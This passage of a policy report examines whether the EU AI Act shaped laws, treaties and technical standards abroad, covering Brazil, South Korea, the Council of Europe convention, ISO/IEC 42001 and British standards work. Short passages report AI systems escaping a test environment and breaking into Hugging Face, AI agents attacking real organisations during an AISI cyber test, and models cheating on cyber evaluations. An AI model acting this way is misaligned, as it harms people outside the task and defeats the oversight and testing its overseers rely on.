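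The Act has clearly added a duty to answer to a regulator. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says the Office expected developers to have documentation ready and to have signed the Code or found another way to comply. His firm represents developers in the EU, so he has seen this at first hand but also earns his living from it.

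In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their safety and security practices in response (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Even if the answers describe major changes, the Act may not be the cause, because both companies would have had good reasons to change after incidents that made headlines around the world.

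The duty to report incidents may not have worked well at first. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post. If he was right, OpenAI gave the EU no early warning of one of the year's most serious incidents, even though it had signed the Code a year earlier.

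Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But its model evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Campaigners and researchers wrote to EU leaders in November, warning that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims, including those about test results and computing power.

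So far, OpenAI's fixes to GPT-5 after AISI's tests are a clearer example of changed conduct. The EU's powers may lead to similar fixes while relying less on companies' goodwill, but the EU has had those powers for only four months.

### Products that came late to Europe

A company that dislikes EU rules can also delay a product in Europe or offer a different version there. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article, says that some American companies responded to earlier digital laws by making versions specifically for Europe. There are several well-known cases involving AI:

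| Product | First launch elsewhere | What happened in the EU | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Google's Bard chatbot** | March 2023 | Launched in July 2023 | Questions from Ireland's privacy regulator under the GDPR |
| **Meta AI assistant** | September 2023 | Launched in March 2025 with fewer features | A dispute under the GDPR over training on Europeans' posts |
| **ChatGPT's advanced voice mode** | September 2024 | Launched in October 2024 | Unclear |
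| **Llama 3.2 models that interpret images** | September 2024 | Meta's licence excluded developers based in the EU | Meta blamed unpredictable regulation, and the GDPR was the main dispute |
| **Apple Intelligence on iPhones** | October 2024 | Launched in March 2025 | Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law |
| **OpenAI's Sora video generator** | December 2024 | Launched in February 2025 | Unclear |

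The AI Act is a poor explanation for most of these cases. Its first bans took effect in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025, after all six products had launched elsewhere. Companies can react to a law before it applies, but Google and Meta were already in disputes over privacy, and Apple cited a different law.

OpenAI's voice mode is a more plausible case. Some observers suspected that the company was worried about the Act's ban on AI that reads people's emotions at work or school. But OpenAI launched voice mode in the EU more than three months before that ban took effect, so the ban can't have been much of an obstacle. OpenAI also withheld Sora from Britain and Switzerland, where the AI Act doesn't apply, which suggests a wider concern.

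These cases show that companies can treat Europe separately when they want to, which counts against the Brussels effect, but they don't show that the AI Act drives products out of Europe. Apple, Meta and OpenAI all kept features from Europeans for weeks or months while selling them elsewhere. Meta did this even with models that anybody outside the EU could download, by using a licence rather than a technical barrier. The Brussels Times article argues that separate AI governance systems for different markets could prove too complex and costly. That may be true of risk management, but it clearly isn't true of every feature.

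Keeping a model out of Europe would damage the EU's influence more than releasing a separate European version, because the Act's duties generally begin when a company offers a model there. The known pressure to hold back Claude Mythos 5.1 came from the White House, not Brussels. But if developers regularly release their most capable models at home first, the EU will have little power over those models when they are newest and least understood.

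## Did other governments copy the AI Act?

Other governments have borrowed ideas from the AI Act more often than they have copied it. By December 2026 no large economy outside Europe had a law that combined the Act's risk categories, bans, duties on general-purpose models and heavy fines, although Brazil was considering one. This also limits the Act's effect on companies, because a developer that can confine a costly safeguard to Europe has much more reason to do so when other big markets don't require it.

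### What the laws and bills contain

The AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels: banned uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour; high-risk uses; uses subject only to transparency rules; and all other uses, which it does not regulate.

| | Status in late 2026 | Risk categories | Banned uses | General-purpose models | Largest fine | Main regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | In force, high-risk rules still to come | Four levels | Yes | Yes | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | AI Office and national authorities |
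| **South Korea** | In force since January 2026 | One special category, "high-impact" | No | Safety duties above a computing threshold | ₩30 million (about €21,000) | Science ministry |
| **Japan** | In force since 2025 | None | No | No specific duties | None | A policy headquarters under the prime minister |
| **Brazil** | Bill before the lower house | Four levels | Yes | Yes | R$50 million or 2% of turnover | Data protection agency, with sector regulators |
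| **Canada** | Bill lapsed in January 2025 | One special category, "high-impact" | No list | Yes, in proposed amendments | C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue | A commissioner under the industry ministry |
| **Peru** | Law of 2023, detailed rules of 2025 | Banned, high-risk and other uses | Yes | No specific duties | Little enforcement | Digital government secretariat |

Among the larger economies, Brazil has the bill closest to the Act, but it isn't a copy. According to Vilela's summary, the Senate's text bans weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, whereas the AI Act doesn't cover military uses. *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) reports that the bill would also make AI developers pay copyright owners, which the Act does not.

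The bill has moved slowly. The Senate approved it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*). A special committee of the Chamber then held 12 public hearings between May and September (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). In May 2026, Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) expected the bill to return to the Chamber's agenda alongside a government bill to create the regulatory system. Six months later, Caldero was still writing about its progress through the Chamber.

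South Korea's law shares some of the Act's vocabulary but requires much less of companies. According to CEPA, developers of high-impact systems file a risk review with the science ministry and can choose to seek outside certification. Officials do most of their checking once a system is on the market. In the EU, a company with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €70 million for using a banned system, more than 3,000 times the Korean maximum.

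Canada introduced its AI bill in June 2022, just over a year after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, and took a similar approach to risk. The bill died when the prime minister suspended Parliament in January 2025. Japan's law, by contrast, mostly promotes AI research and use, and relies on companies to cooperate with official guidance.

Norway is adopting the AI Act itself, but it belongs to the European Economic Area, whose members take on most of the EU's single-market law in return for access to that market. Its adoption reflects the EU's market power, exercised through an old treaty, and is little evidence of whether Norwegians would have chosen the Act for its own sake.

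### Why few governments followed

Anda Bologa's *Burying the Brussels Effect* (CEPA, 2025) is the best-known attempt to count the countries that followed the Act. Bologa found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. Peru was the exception, with two AI laws that echo the Act and another seventeen bills, though analysts doubted that it had the means to enforce them. The UK, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Singapore and Japan had all chosen lighter approaches.

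Bologa's count should exclude Canada, whose bill she described as uncertain when it had already lapsed. But Kazakhstan adopted an AI law in November 2025 that bans social scoring and manipulative systems, much as the EU does, and Vietnam passed one a month later that sorts AI into three levels of risk. So more countries may have followed the Act than she found, mostly ones with small AI industries.

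It was also early to count how many governments had copied the AI Act. The GDPR replaced a 1995 directive, so other governments had been borrowing from European privacy rules for more than twenty years before it applied, while the AI Act had no similar predecessor.

Bologa collects several explanations for the slow uptake:

- The Act is hard to copy. Ugo Pagallo, a law professor in Turin, complains of a "patchwork" of product-safety audits, rights tests and voluntary codes that even EU lawyers struggle to follow.
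- The EU legislated before international bodies such as the G7 and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had finished their own work on AI.
- Companies bear much of the cost before they can sell anything, because they have to document and assess their systems first.
- Many governments expect AI to bring more benefits than risks, whereas almost all agree that privacy needs protection.

South Korea fits the cost explanation fairly well, since its legislators kept the AI Act's idea of special rules for risky systems but dropped the heavy checks before release.

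A more important reason is probably that copying the Act brings a country so little. Governments that copied the GDPR hoped to keep data flowing from Europe, and the Commission can let data flow freely to a country once it recognises that country's privacy law as good enough. The AI Act has no such arrangement. If Brazil passes an identical law, a Brazilian company that wants to sell a hiring system in Germany will still have to satisfy the EU's rules.

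Bologa thought that one widely publicized failure could still prompt politicians to look for a ready-made law like the AI Act. The AI incidents of 2026 were serious enough to count as such failures, but so far politicians have responded in other ways. Burnham responded with a plan for shared principles, and American states have written narrower laws for frontier developers.

### Borrowing ideas without copying the law

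Counting copies of the AI Act may miss some of the EU's influence, because a government can learn from a law without reproducing it. In *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, Almada (2025) expected the Act to be influential, but less so than the GDPR. The first obstacle he identifies is friction, as when a country lacks the lawyers and engineers to run such a complicated system. The second is active resistance from companies that find the rules too burdensome or from legislators who want a local solution.

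Almada thinks that even where countries write their own rules, regulators will share many concepts, including ideas about managing risk and the definition of an AI system. Regulators could then understand each other's laws and learn from each other's mistakes, and a company could reuse some of its paperwork. But he also warns that laws built on the same concepts could all fail together when the technology changes.

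This is a fair reply to anyone who counts only full copies, but it is weaker as evidence of European influence, because some of the shared concepts didn't come from Europe. The definition of an AI system, for example, came from the OECD. The Commission's first draft had defined AI by listing technical methods, and EU legislators dropped the list to match what other countries were using.

Risk-based regulation is older than the AI Act, so the phrase "risk-based" in another country's law is little proof that it copied the Act. A specific list of high-risk uses, or a ban worded like the EU's, would be much better evidence. By that standard, the case for EU influence is good in Brazil, Peru and Kazakhstan and fairly weak in South Korea.

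The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* reports that India has looked to the Act for inspiration, particularly on human oversight and a central authority. But the Indian government's guidelines of November 2025 concluded that the country didn't need a separate AI law for now, so any influence the Act had on Indian officials did not lead them to impose its duties.

Privacy Laws & Business names Chile as another country whose legislators have emulated the Act. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 that, according to Almada, American lawyers described as influenced by the EU's approach. A state law does not set federal policy, however, and Almada also notes that President Trump has moved against EU rules he considers unfair.

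### Could success abroad undermine the EU's own aims?

In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) worry that the Act could become a model for other countries and still damage the values that the EU wants to promote. Most critics worry instead that the Act will not spread.

Their argument starts with the limits on the EU's powers. Its members have given it the power to make rules for the single market, but no general power to legislate on fundamental rights. The Commission therefore wrote most of the AI Act as a product-safety law, like the ones for toys and machinery. The developer of a high-risk system has to meet technical requirements, usually checks its own compliance, and can then sell the system throughout the EU.

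Product-safety law treats risk as the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. This works reasonably well for a machine that might injure its operator, but less well for harms that are hard to measure, such as a loss of dignity, or that build up from many small intrusions. One recording of a trip to the shops does little damage, but thousands could reveal a person's religion, illnesses and friends. An inspector who looked at each camera separately might still find nothing seriously wrong.

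Almada and Radu conclude from this that the Act will have less reach than the EU hopes in countries that protect rights more directly, because a company that meets the European rules will still have more to do there. They also conclude that the Act's gaps will spread wherever the Act does. Companies and the public may assume that a product that meets strict European standards must respect people's rights. Governments with few experts of their own may copy the whole design, even though they have the power to legislate on rights directly.

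The first conclusion has held up well in Brazil. Almada writes that Brazil's bill takes its framework from the AI Act and strengthens rights protections. A company that complied with the Act would not automatically comply with the bill. In Bradford's terms, EU rules lose some of their influence when they are no longer the strictest.

Almada and Radu's second conclusion is harder to test because so few countries have copied the Act. They thought legislators were less likely than companies to reproduce the Act's gaps. Legislators can add whatever they like, as the Brazilians have done.

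### The Council of Europe's convention

The clearest danger Almada and Radu saw was that the EU would use a treaty to spread the AI Act's approach, when the treaty could have made up for what the Act lacked. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, was negotiating a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its draft of December 2023 started from principles such as dignity and equality, which would apply to all kinds of AI. But in November 2022 EU governments had authorised the Commission to negotiate on the EU's behalf. The Commission's draft instructions were to seek a text fully compatible with the AI Act, with a risk-based approach and a role for technical standards and certification.

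The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, celebrated in a post quoted by Eunews, writing, "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global."

The Council of Europe's AI convention leaves out much of what is in the AI Act. It requires governments to manage AI's risks to human rights, but it has no list of high-risk uses, no European-style bans and no fines. Each government can also choose whether to apply the convention's principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Negotiators settled on this largely because the United States did not want the treaty to bind companies automatically. If the convention is weaker than human rights lawyers had hoped, the United States is at least as responsible as the EU.

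Governments have used this freedom differently, as the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* show. Norway will apply the convention's principles to companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the principles to companies by implementing the AI Act, and added that other EU laws might help.

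So Almada and Radu were partly right. Companies in the EU will encounter the convention mainly through the AI Act, the product-safety law whose gaps the convention might have filled. But the convention doesn't oblige anyone outside the EU to adopt the Act. The EU secured a treaty it could join without changing the Act, which is useful, but it did not get the Act's rules into the treaty.

The list of signatories to the convention makes the EU's influence look wider than it is. By mid-June 2026, the EU and 20 countries had signed, including the United States, Japan, Canada and the UK. Seven of the 20 are candidates for EU membership, and three more (Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) already follow its single-market rules. These ten have strong reasons to stay close to the EU whatever they think of the convention.

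Few governments have done more than sign the convention. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 and was the only party on the Dutch list to have done so. According to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, it needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so all three of those were still needed.

### Is the EU imposing its rules on poorer countries?

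Some critics say that poorer countries follow the EU because they have little choice. Bhatti (2026), in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, calls this "regulatory imperialism". She argues that the EU uses access to its market to push its rules on countries that had no say in writing them. Those countries then spend scarce money on compliance, and their small firms struggle to compete with large Western ones. She wants them to reject European-style AI laws and write flexible rules with their neighbours.

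Bhatti wrote her paper for the Center for Data Innovation, which is affiliated with ITIF, an American think tank. ITIF's supporters include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have a strong interest in stopping EU rules from spreading. That is a reason to look closely at her evidence, though it doesn't make her wrong.

Her best evidence concerns privacy. The EU had recognised the privacy laws of 16 places, and only two of them, Argentina and Uruguay, were in the Global South. The EU supported Kenya's data protection bill and later praised it as a model, but had still not recognised Kenya's law. If the reward for copying is easier trade, Kenya copied the EU without getting that reward. She also cited Brazil, but the EU recognised its law in January 2026, the month her paper appeared.

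Her economic figures are less convincing. She cites a study in which data restrictions cut South Africa's output by 9.1% and Indonesia's by 7.8% between 2013 and 2018. The GDPR began to apply only in May 2018, so copying it can hardly have caused those losses.

The larger problem is that the argument doesn't transfer easily from privacy to AI, because the Commission cannot offer or withhold recognition of a country's AI law as it can with a privacy law. The EU can still apply pressure through aid, training and trade talks, but it lacks the main lever that Bhatti describes. Few countries have copied the Act, which suggests that the EU isn't coercing many governments.

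Brazilian supporters of regulation also had domestic reasons for wanting it. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of Brazilian digital-rights groups, argued for the bill in its *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei n° 2338/2023* (2023). It warned that without regulation, AI would reproduce discrimination already built into Brazilian society, including racist and colonial attitudes. On this view, the threat of colonialism came from unregulated technology, much of it foreign, rather than from European law.

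Companies and their allies have doubts, and the Elcano Royal Institute reports that some South African civil society groups are also wary of following Europe uncritically. Their concern is reasonable, because a law that relies on well-funded regulators and a large testing industry may do little good in a country that has neither, even if the country adopted it voluntarily.

### What the EU postponed, and whether it mattered abroad

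In 2026 the EU itself drew back from part of the Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July, paused high-risk rules, most of which were due to apply six days later. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* quotes one of the European Parliament's negotiators as saying the pause would help Europe "become an AI continent" by supporting start-ups. Another reason was that the technical standards companies needed were late.

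The Omnibus made these main changes:

- **High-risk uses.** The rules for AI in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.
- **AI inside regulated products.** The rules for AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys moved to 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.
- **New bans.** Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse.
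- **Checking for bias.** Companies have more freedom to process sensitive personal data when they are looking for discrimination in their systems.
- **Enforcement.** The AI Office has a larger role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).
- **Help for companies.** Kroet reported simpler rules for small and medium-sized firms, and an EU-wide scheme in which developers can test products before launch.

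The National Law Review warned companies not to mistake this for a broad pause on AI regulation, and the duties for general-purpose models and the original bans did stay in place. But the high-risk rules are the core of the Act and the part that Brazil and Canada had drawn on most.

While the Omnibus was still a proposal, the Elcano Royal Institute warned that narrowing the Act could damage its reputation. The institute already considered the Act a poor model because of what it left out. It found that the Act extensively covered only one of nine malicious uses of AI, state surveillance, and did not directly cover four others, including biological weapons and autonomous weapons. Europeans have other laws against many of these dangers, but a country that copied only the AI Act would not get them.

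The Omnibus improved the Act slightly on this measure, since it addressed two gaps that the institute had identified, sexual images made without consent and child abuse material. The institute probably overrates completeness, though, because governments that declined to copy the Act seem to have wanted less regulation.

There is little sign so far that the EU's retreat changed minds abroad. By the time the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, Canada's bill had lapsed and South Korea and Japan had chosen lighter laws, so the Omnibus cannot explain those decisions. Brazil is the most useful case because its legislators were still deciding. In June 2026, a month after EU negotiators agreed on the delay, a committee of the Chamber approved a separate bill on the rights of people who use AI. The bill includes human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according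 to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). At least some Brazilian legislators were therefore still willing to regulate. The main bill did not advance, but it had been stalled for over a year and Brazil held a general election in October, so the EU's retreat may not be the reason.

The delay could still affect whether other governments copy the Act later. A simpler and cheaper Act would answer two of the complaints Bologa collected, and so might be easier to copy. But if Crum is right that regulators borrow what they have seen work, they will have no EU example to follow on high-risk AI until the end of 2027. Until then, a government that wants to see how such rules work in practice can look at South Korea, which has regulated high-impact systems since January 2026.

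## Has safety leadership given these states more say over technical standards?

Safety leadership has given these states some more say over technical standards, though less than they hoped for. The clearest case is Britain, which turned its own guidance on AI cybersecurity into a European standard. The EU wanted to set the world's standard for AI, but it found that the main international standard didn't fit its law and has spent years writing its own.

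Standards can give a state influence abroad where its laws don't, because a foreign government can adopt a test method without copying the law behind it. Standards also determine much of what a law requires in practice. Crum describes the AI Act as "very procedural" and open-ended. For instance, it requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate but largely leaves how companies should measure accuracy to standards.

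*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that almost everyone wants standards for frontier AI, but that people often don't make clear what kind they mean. A text that forty countries voted on and free software that most testers happen to use may both be called standards, and states influence them in different ways.

### How countries make an international AI standard

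The standards bodies ISO and IEC run a joint committee on information technology, which set up an AI subcommittee, SC 42, in 2017. SC 42's members are national standards bodies, one per country, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI), the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and the Standardization Administration of China. About 40 are full members, and the EU has no seat of its own.

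A standard usually goes through five stages:

1. **Proposal.** A national body proposes a project, often with a first draft. Two-thirds of the full members voting have to approve it, and in a committee of this size at least five have to promise experts.
2. **Drafting.** National bodies send experts to a working group. A convenor runs its meetings, and a project editor keeps the text and works through the comments.
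3. **Committee draft.** National bodies comment on successive versions until the committee's leaders judge that there is consensus.
4. **National vote.** The text passes if two-thirds of the full members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. **Publication.** This tends to come about three years after the project started.

If all 40 full members vote for or against a text and nobody else votes, it needs at least 30 votes to pass, and 11 against will block it. More than a dozen EU countries are full members, so they could block a text by voting together, but they would need roughly as many votes again from other countries to pass one. Britain, the United States and China have one vote each.

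Outright defeats are rare, though, and most of the influence comes earlier. Whoever proposes a project defines its scope and often supplies the draft that others must argue to change. The editor cannot overrule the group but chooses the wording when several options are acceptable. This is why the firms Büthe and Mattli surveyed put early involvement far ahead of other ways to change a draft.

### Who holds the posts?

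The posts in SC 42's early years went to the following countries:

| Post | Country |
|---|---|
| **Secretariat** | United States |
| **Chair** | United States |
| **Working group on foundations, including terms and management systems** | Canada |
| **Working group on data** | United States |
| **Working group on trustworthiness** | Ireland |
| **Working group on use cases** | Japan |
| **Working group on computational approaches** | China |

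The United States had three of the seven posts and Britain had none, although British experts have edited some of the committee's texts. The one EU country on the list led the group on trustworthiness, the subject closest to the AI Act.

The committee filled these posts before any of the three governments had done much to lead on AI safety, so they can't be a reward for that leadership. The American share more likely reflects the country's long-standing role in information technology standards, where ANSI also runs the secretariat of the parent committee.

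A table like this is an unreliable measure of national power, though American commentators worried about China's growing presence in standards bodies have read such figures that way. One difficulty is deciding which country a post belongs to. Wael William Diab chaired SC 42 through the American secretariat, but when the committee first met, in Beijing in 2018, he worked for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Under ISO's rules he counts for neither country, since a chair has to set national positions aside.

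The number of experts a country sends is also a poor measure of its influence, because a multinational company can have employees in several national delegations, and a large delegation may show only that many companies in that country could afford the travel. Counting proposals gives a glossary the same weight as a set of safety requirements. None of these figures shows whether a country's wording survived or whether anybody uses the finished standard. Tracing the wording would require comparing particular clauses from draft to draft, and committees generally keep their drafts private.

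### What gives a voluntary standard its force?

World Trade Organization rules give governments a reason to use international standards, because a regulation based on one is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A government may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for its purpose, but another member can challenge that decision.

The EU lost such a case in 2002. It had reserved the name "sardines" for one species, common in European waters, although an international food standard allowed other species to carry the name with a label such as "Pacific sardines". Peru, which fished one of those species, brought the complaint.

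A similar ruling on AI is unlikely soon. These rules cover goods, so they apply more clearly to AI inside a lift or a medical scanner than to a chatbot sold as an online service. The WTO's appeals body has also had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019. For now, the rule mainly gives trade officials an argument to use against each other.

European standards have a more direct route into law. Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, can adopt an ISO or IEC text unchanged or write their own. Once they adopt a European standard, their national members must adopt it too and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it. If the Commission then cites it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers.

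The EU could have saved itself a lot of work by using international standards for the AI Act, and foreign companies would have welcomed it. It did this for some of the groundwork, where CEN and CENELEC have adopted SC 42's texts on AI terminology, machine learning, the life cycle of data, software quality and risk management guidance. In these cases the EU took standards from the international committee rather than supplying them.

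### Why the EU's own standards are late

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards by 30 April 2025 on ten subjects: risk management, datasets, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and ways to check compliance. They gave the work to their joint AI committee, JTC 21, which dates from 2021.

The deadline was always optimistic. The Commission requested the standards while EU legislators were still negotiating the Act, which was not final until mid-2024. That left the committee less than a year to turn the final text into detailed requirements, whereas an international standard tends to take about three years. Some of the subjects were also new to standards bodies. Engineers have long experience of specifying how hot an appliance may get, but very little of specifying when a hiring system has treated applicants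 fairly enough.

JTC 21 missed the deadline. Its draft on quality management, prEN 18286, was the first standard written for the Act to go out for public comment, on 30 October 2025. That month CEN and CENELEC also agreed, as exceptional measures, that small groups would finish the most delayed drafts and that a draft could skip the final vote if it did well in the public enquiry. They hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The Commission would still have to assess and cite them before companies got the legal benefit.

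Skipping the final vote saves months, but it takes away national bodies' last chance to reject a text. Small drafting groups are quicker partly because fewer people can object. These shortcuts might be worth taking to give companies something to work with before December 2027, when the postponed rules on high-risk uses begin to apply. But if the standards look hurried, countries outside the EU will probably find them easier to ignore.

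The delay in the standards matters more for the EU's influence abroad than for compliance. The EU legislated first, but in a coordination game the advantage goes to whoever first commits to a workable method, and the EU has none to offer until the standards are ready. Foreign regulators and companies that wanted a method have had to look elsewhere.

### Did Europe shape ISO/IEC 42001?

ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI: adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, monitor the results and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation does these things. Within about 18 months, Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses, Microsoft and Anthropic were all certified for some of their services, though no law required it.

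The standard and the Act look similar, but JTC 21 could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001 for the quality management that the Act requires. They differ in three ways that matter:

- **What risk means.** ISO's management standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The Act is concerned with the risk of harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.
- **What the auditor examines.** A certificate covers an organisation's way of working, and the organisation chooses which of its activities to include. The Act's duties attach to each high-risk system.
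- **Who decides what is acceptable.** ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to consider effects on individuals and society, but the company sets its own criteria. The Act sets some of the limits itself.

A company that sells software for screening job applicants could assess the risk of discrimination, record it, decide that the risk was tolerable and keep its certificate. Under the Act, it would have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable for the applicants.

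The EU did not get its approach into the most important international AI standard. Doing so would have been hard, since EU legislators reached political agreement on the AI Act in the same month the standard appeared. ISO also gives all its management standards a common structure, which leaves limited room for the requirements of a regional law.

Another possible trace of European influence is a single word, "content", in SC 42's terminology standard of 2022. The standard defines an AI system as one that generates "content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that humans define. The Commission's draft Act of 2021 had a very similar list. Both resemble the OECD's 2019 definition, which didn't mention content. SC 42 may have taken the word from the Commission's draft, or both may have picked it up from the experts who worked on the two texts.

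Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI is the better sign of who gained from the delay in the European standards. American lawyers saw the EU's influence in the law, but legislators defined good risk management by reference to ISO/IEC 42001 and a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The European standards did not exist yet, so Colorado could not adopt the EU's methods along with its ideas about regulation.

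The EU could still gain more say over technical standards. Companies that want to sell high-risk systems there will have a strong reason to follow the harmonised standards once they exist, and some may find it cheaper to use them everywhere. But that influence would come from the size of the EU's market, which it would have even without leading on safety.

### Britain's success in cybersecurity

Britain began by trying to get more of its own people onto the committees that write standards. The AI Standards Hub opened in October 2022, run by the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for AI), BSI and the National Physical Laboratory. It offers training, a searchable database of standards, and events where companies, academics and campaigners can learn which projects are open for comment.

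This is a sensible answer to the problem Büthe and Mattli found in the United States, where firms often heard about international projects too late. But the Hub doesn't write standards. A well-used database may lead to more British participation, and that may lead to more British wording in the standards, but each step needs its own evidence.

The evidence from cybersecurity is much better. In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary code of practice for securing AI systems, with 13 principles. It had said beforehand that it wanted to take the code to ETSI, a European standards organisation whose members include companies and public bodies from around the world. In April 2025 ETSI published a technical specification built on the same 13 principles. By January 2026 the specification had become a full European standard, EN 304 223, a status that requires a vote by national standards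 bodies.

This meets the test for influence better than anything else in the British record on standards. The government said in advance what it wanted, another body adopted it, and the British wording is recognisable in the result. Britain had also done this before, when its 2018 code on the security of internet-connected household devices became an ETSI standard in 2020. Other countries have since based labelling schemes on it.

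That precedent makes it harder to credit AI safety leadership, though. British officials knew how to take a code through ETSI because they had done it for products such as doorbells and baby monitors, years before Bletchley. The government's expertise in cybersecurity probably mattered more than its reputation on frontier AI. A competent early draft also met little resistance because almost everybody wants AI systems to be hard to hack. A British draft on when to stop training a dangerous model would be much more contentious.

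BSI is still a member of CEN and CENELEC, so British experts can also help draft the standards for an EU law that doesn't apply in Britain. Their say over the result is limited, because the EU changed its rules in 2022 so that only national standards bodies from the EU and its closest partners make decisions on standards the Commission requests.

### AISI's proposals of October 2026

Britain has chosen to start outside the formal standards bodies for frontier AI. On 12 October, Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that AISI would take a "significant role" in shaping a common understanding of technical standards and would publish an initial view that afternoon of where it wanted progress.

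The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices companies use to manage risk and oversee their systems. It covers the practices and controls that the institute considers most urgent, with particular emphasis on risks that arise while a model is still in development. This emphasis is an important shift because much of the institute's reputation rests on testing models before release, which does nothing about harm a model causes inside the company building it.

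AISI says it does not want to mandate anything. It hopes to work with developers and others on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". There is a gap to fill because international work on AI standards had concentrated on market efficiency and ethical concerns, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) advises others on best practice, but its own record complicates that role. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents took what AISI calls "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. AISI published an incident report, and later an analysis of why one model, Claude Mythos 5, had attempted an attack through the software supply chain. On 1 October it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained, and eleven days later it was advising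 others on best practice. Critics could fairly point this out, but AISI now has first-hand experience of how such controls fail, and it was open about the incident in the way it would like developers to be.

AISI is due to publish details on new international standards "for discussion" before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December, and the Prime Minister's Office says that Burnham has asked AI companies to work with the institute on them. The phrase "for discussion" suggests proposals rather than finished texts. Even if SC 42 approved a project in January 2027, a normal timetable would run well past the Manchester summit that November. By then the G20 could endorse principles or best practice, and perhaps ask the standards bodies to start work, but it could hardly endorse a completed ISO standard.

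Britain also has rivals for this role. CEPA lists a G7 safety project led by Japan and a set of principles and standards from the UN's scientific panel. It also reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for a standard-setting forum led by the United States, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports an American standards body. Hassabis's view should worry British ministers most, because his company is based in London and works closely with AISI. If he would still rather have the standards body in the United States, expertise has not been enough to make Britain the obvious place for one.

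### Standards that nobody voted on

NIST's success is the strongest argument for starting outside the formal bodies. Congress told the agency to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, and NIST published it in January 2023, nearly a year before ISO/IEC 42001 came out. The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST added a profile for generative AI in 2024. The framework is free, companies in many countries use it, and a Texas law in force since January 2026 counts following the generative AI profile in a company's favour.

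The framework spread without an international committee's approval, and the United States did not need a summit to promote it. It came early, from a respected technical agency in the home market of most leading AI companies. Britain can also act early and through a respected technical agency, but it lacks that home market. Inspect, the testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), spread in a similar way. *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* describes an attempt by the institute to share the methods behind its tests as well as the tools.

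Methods matter because two laboratories can use the same software and reach different conclusions. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that standard tests limit how much computing power an AI agent can use, and that raising the limit changes how capable the agent appears. So one laboratory could report that a model can't break into a network, while another could test the same model with a higher limit and find that it can. AISI also found models cheating in all of its cyber tests. A certificate based on such a test would mean little unless testers agreed on the computing limit and on how to check for cheating.

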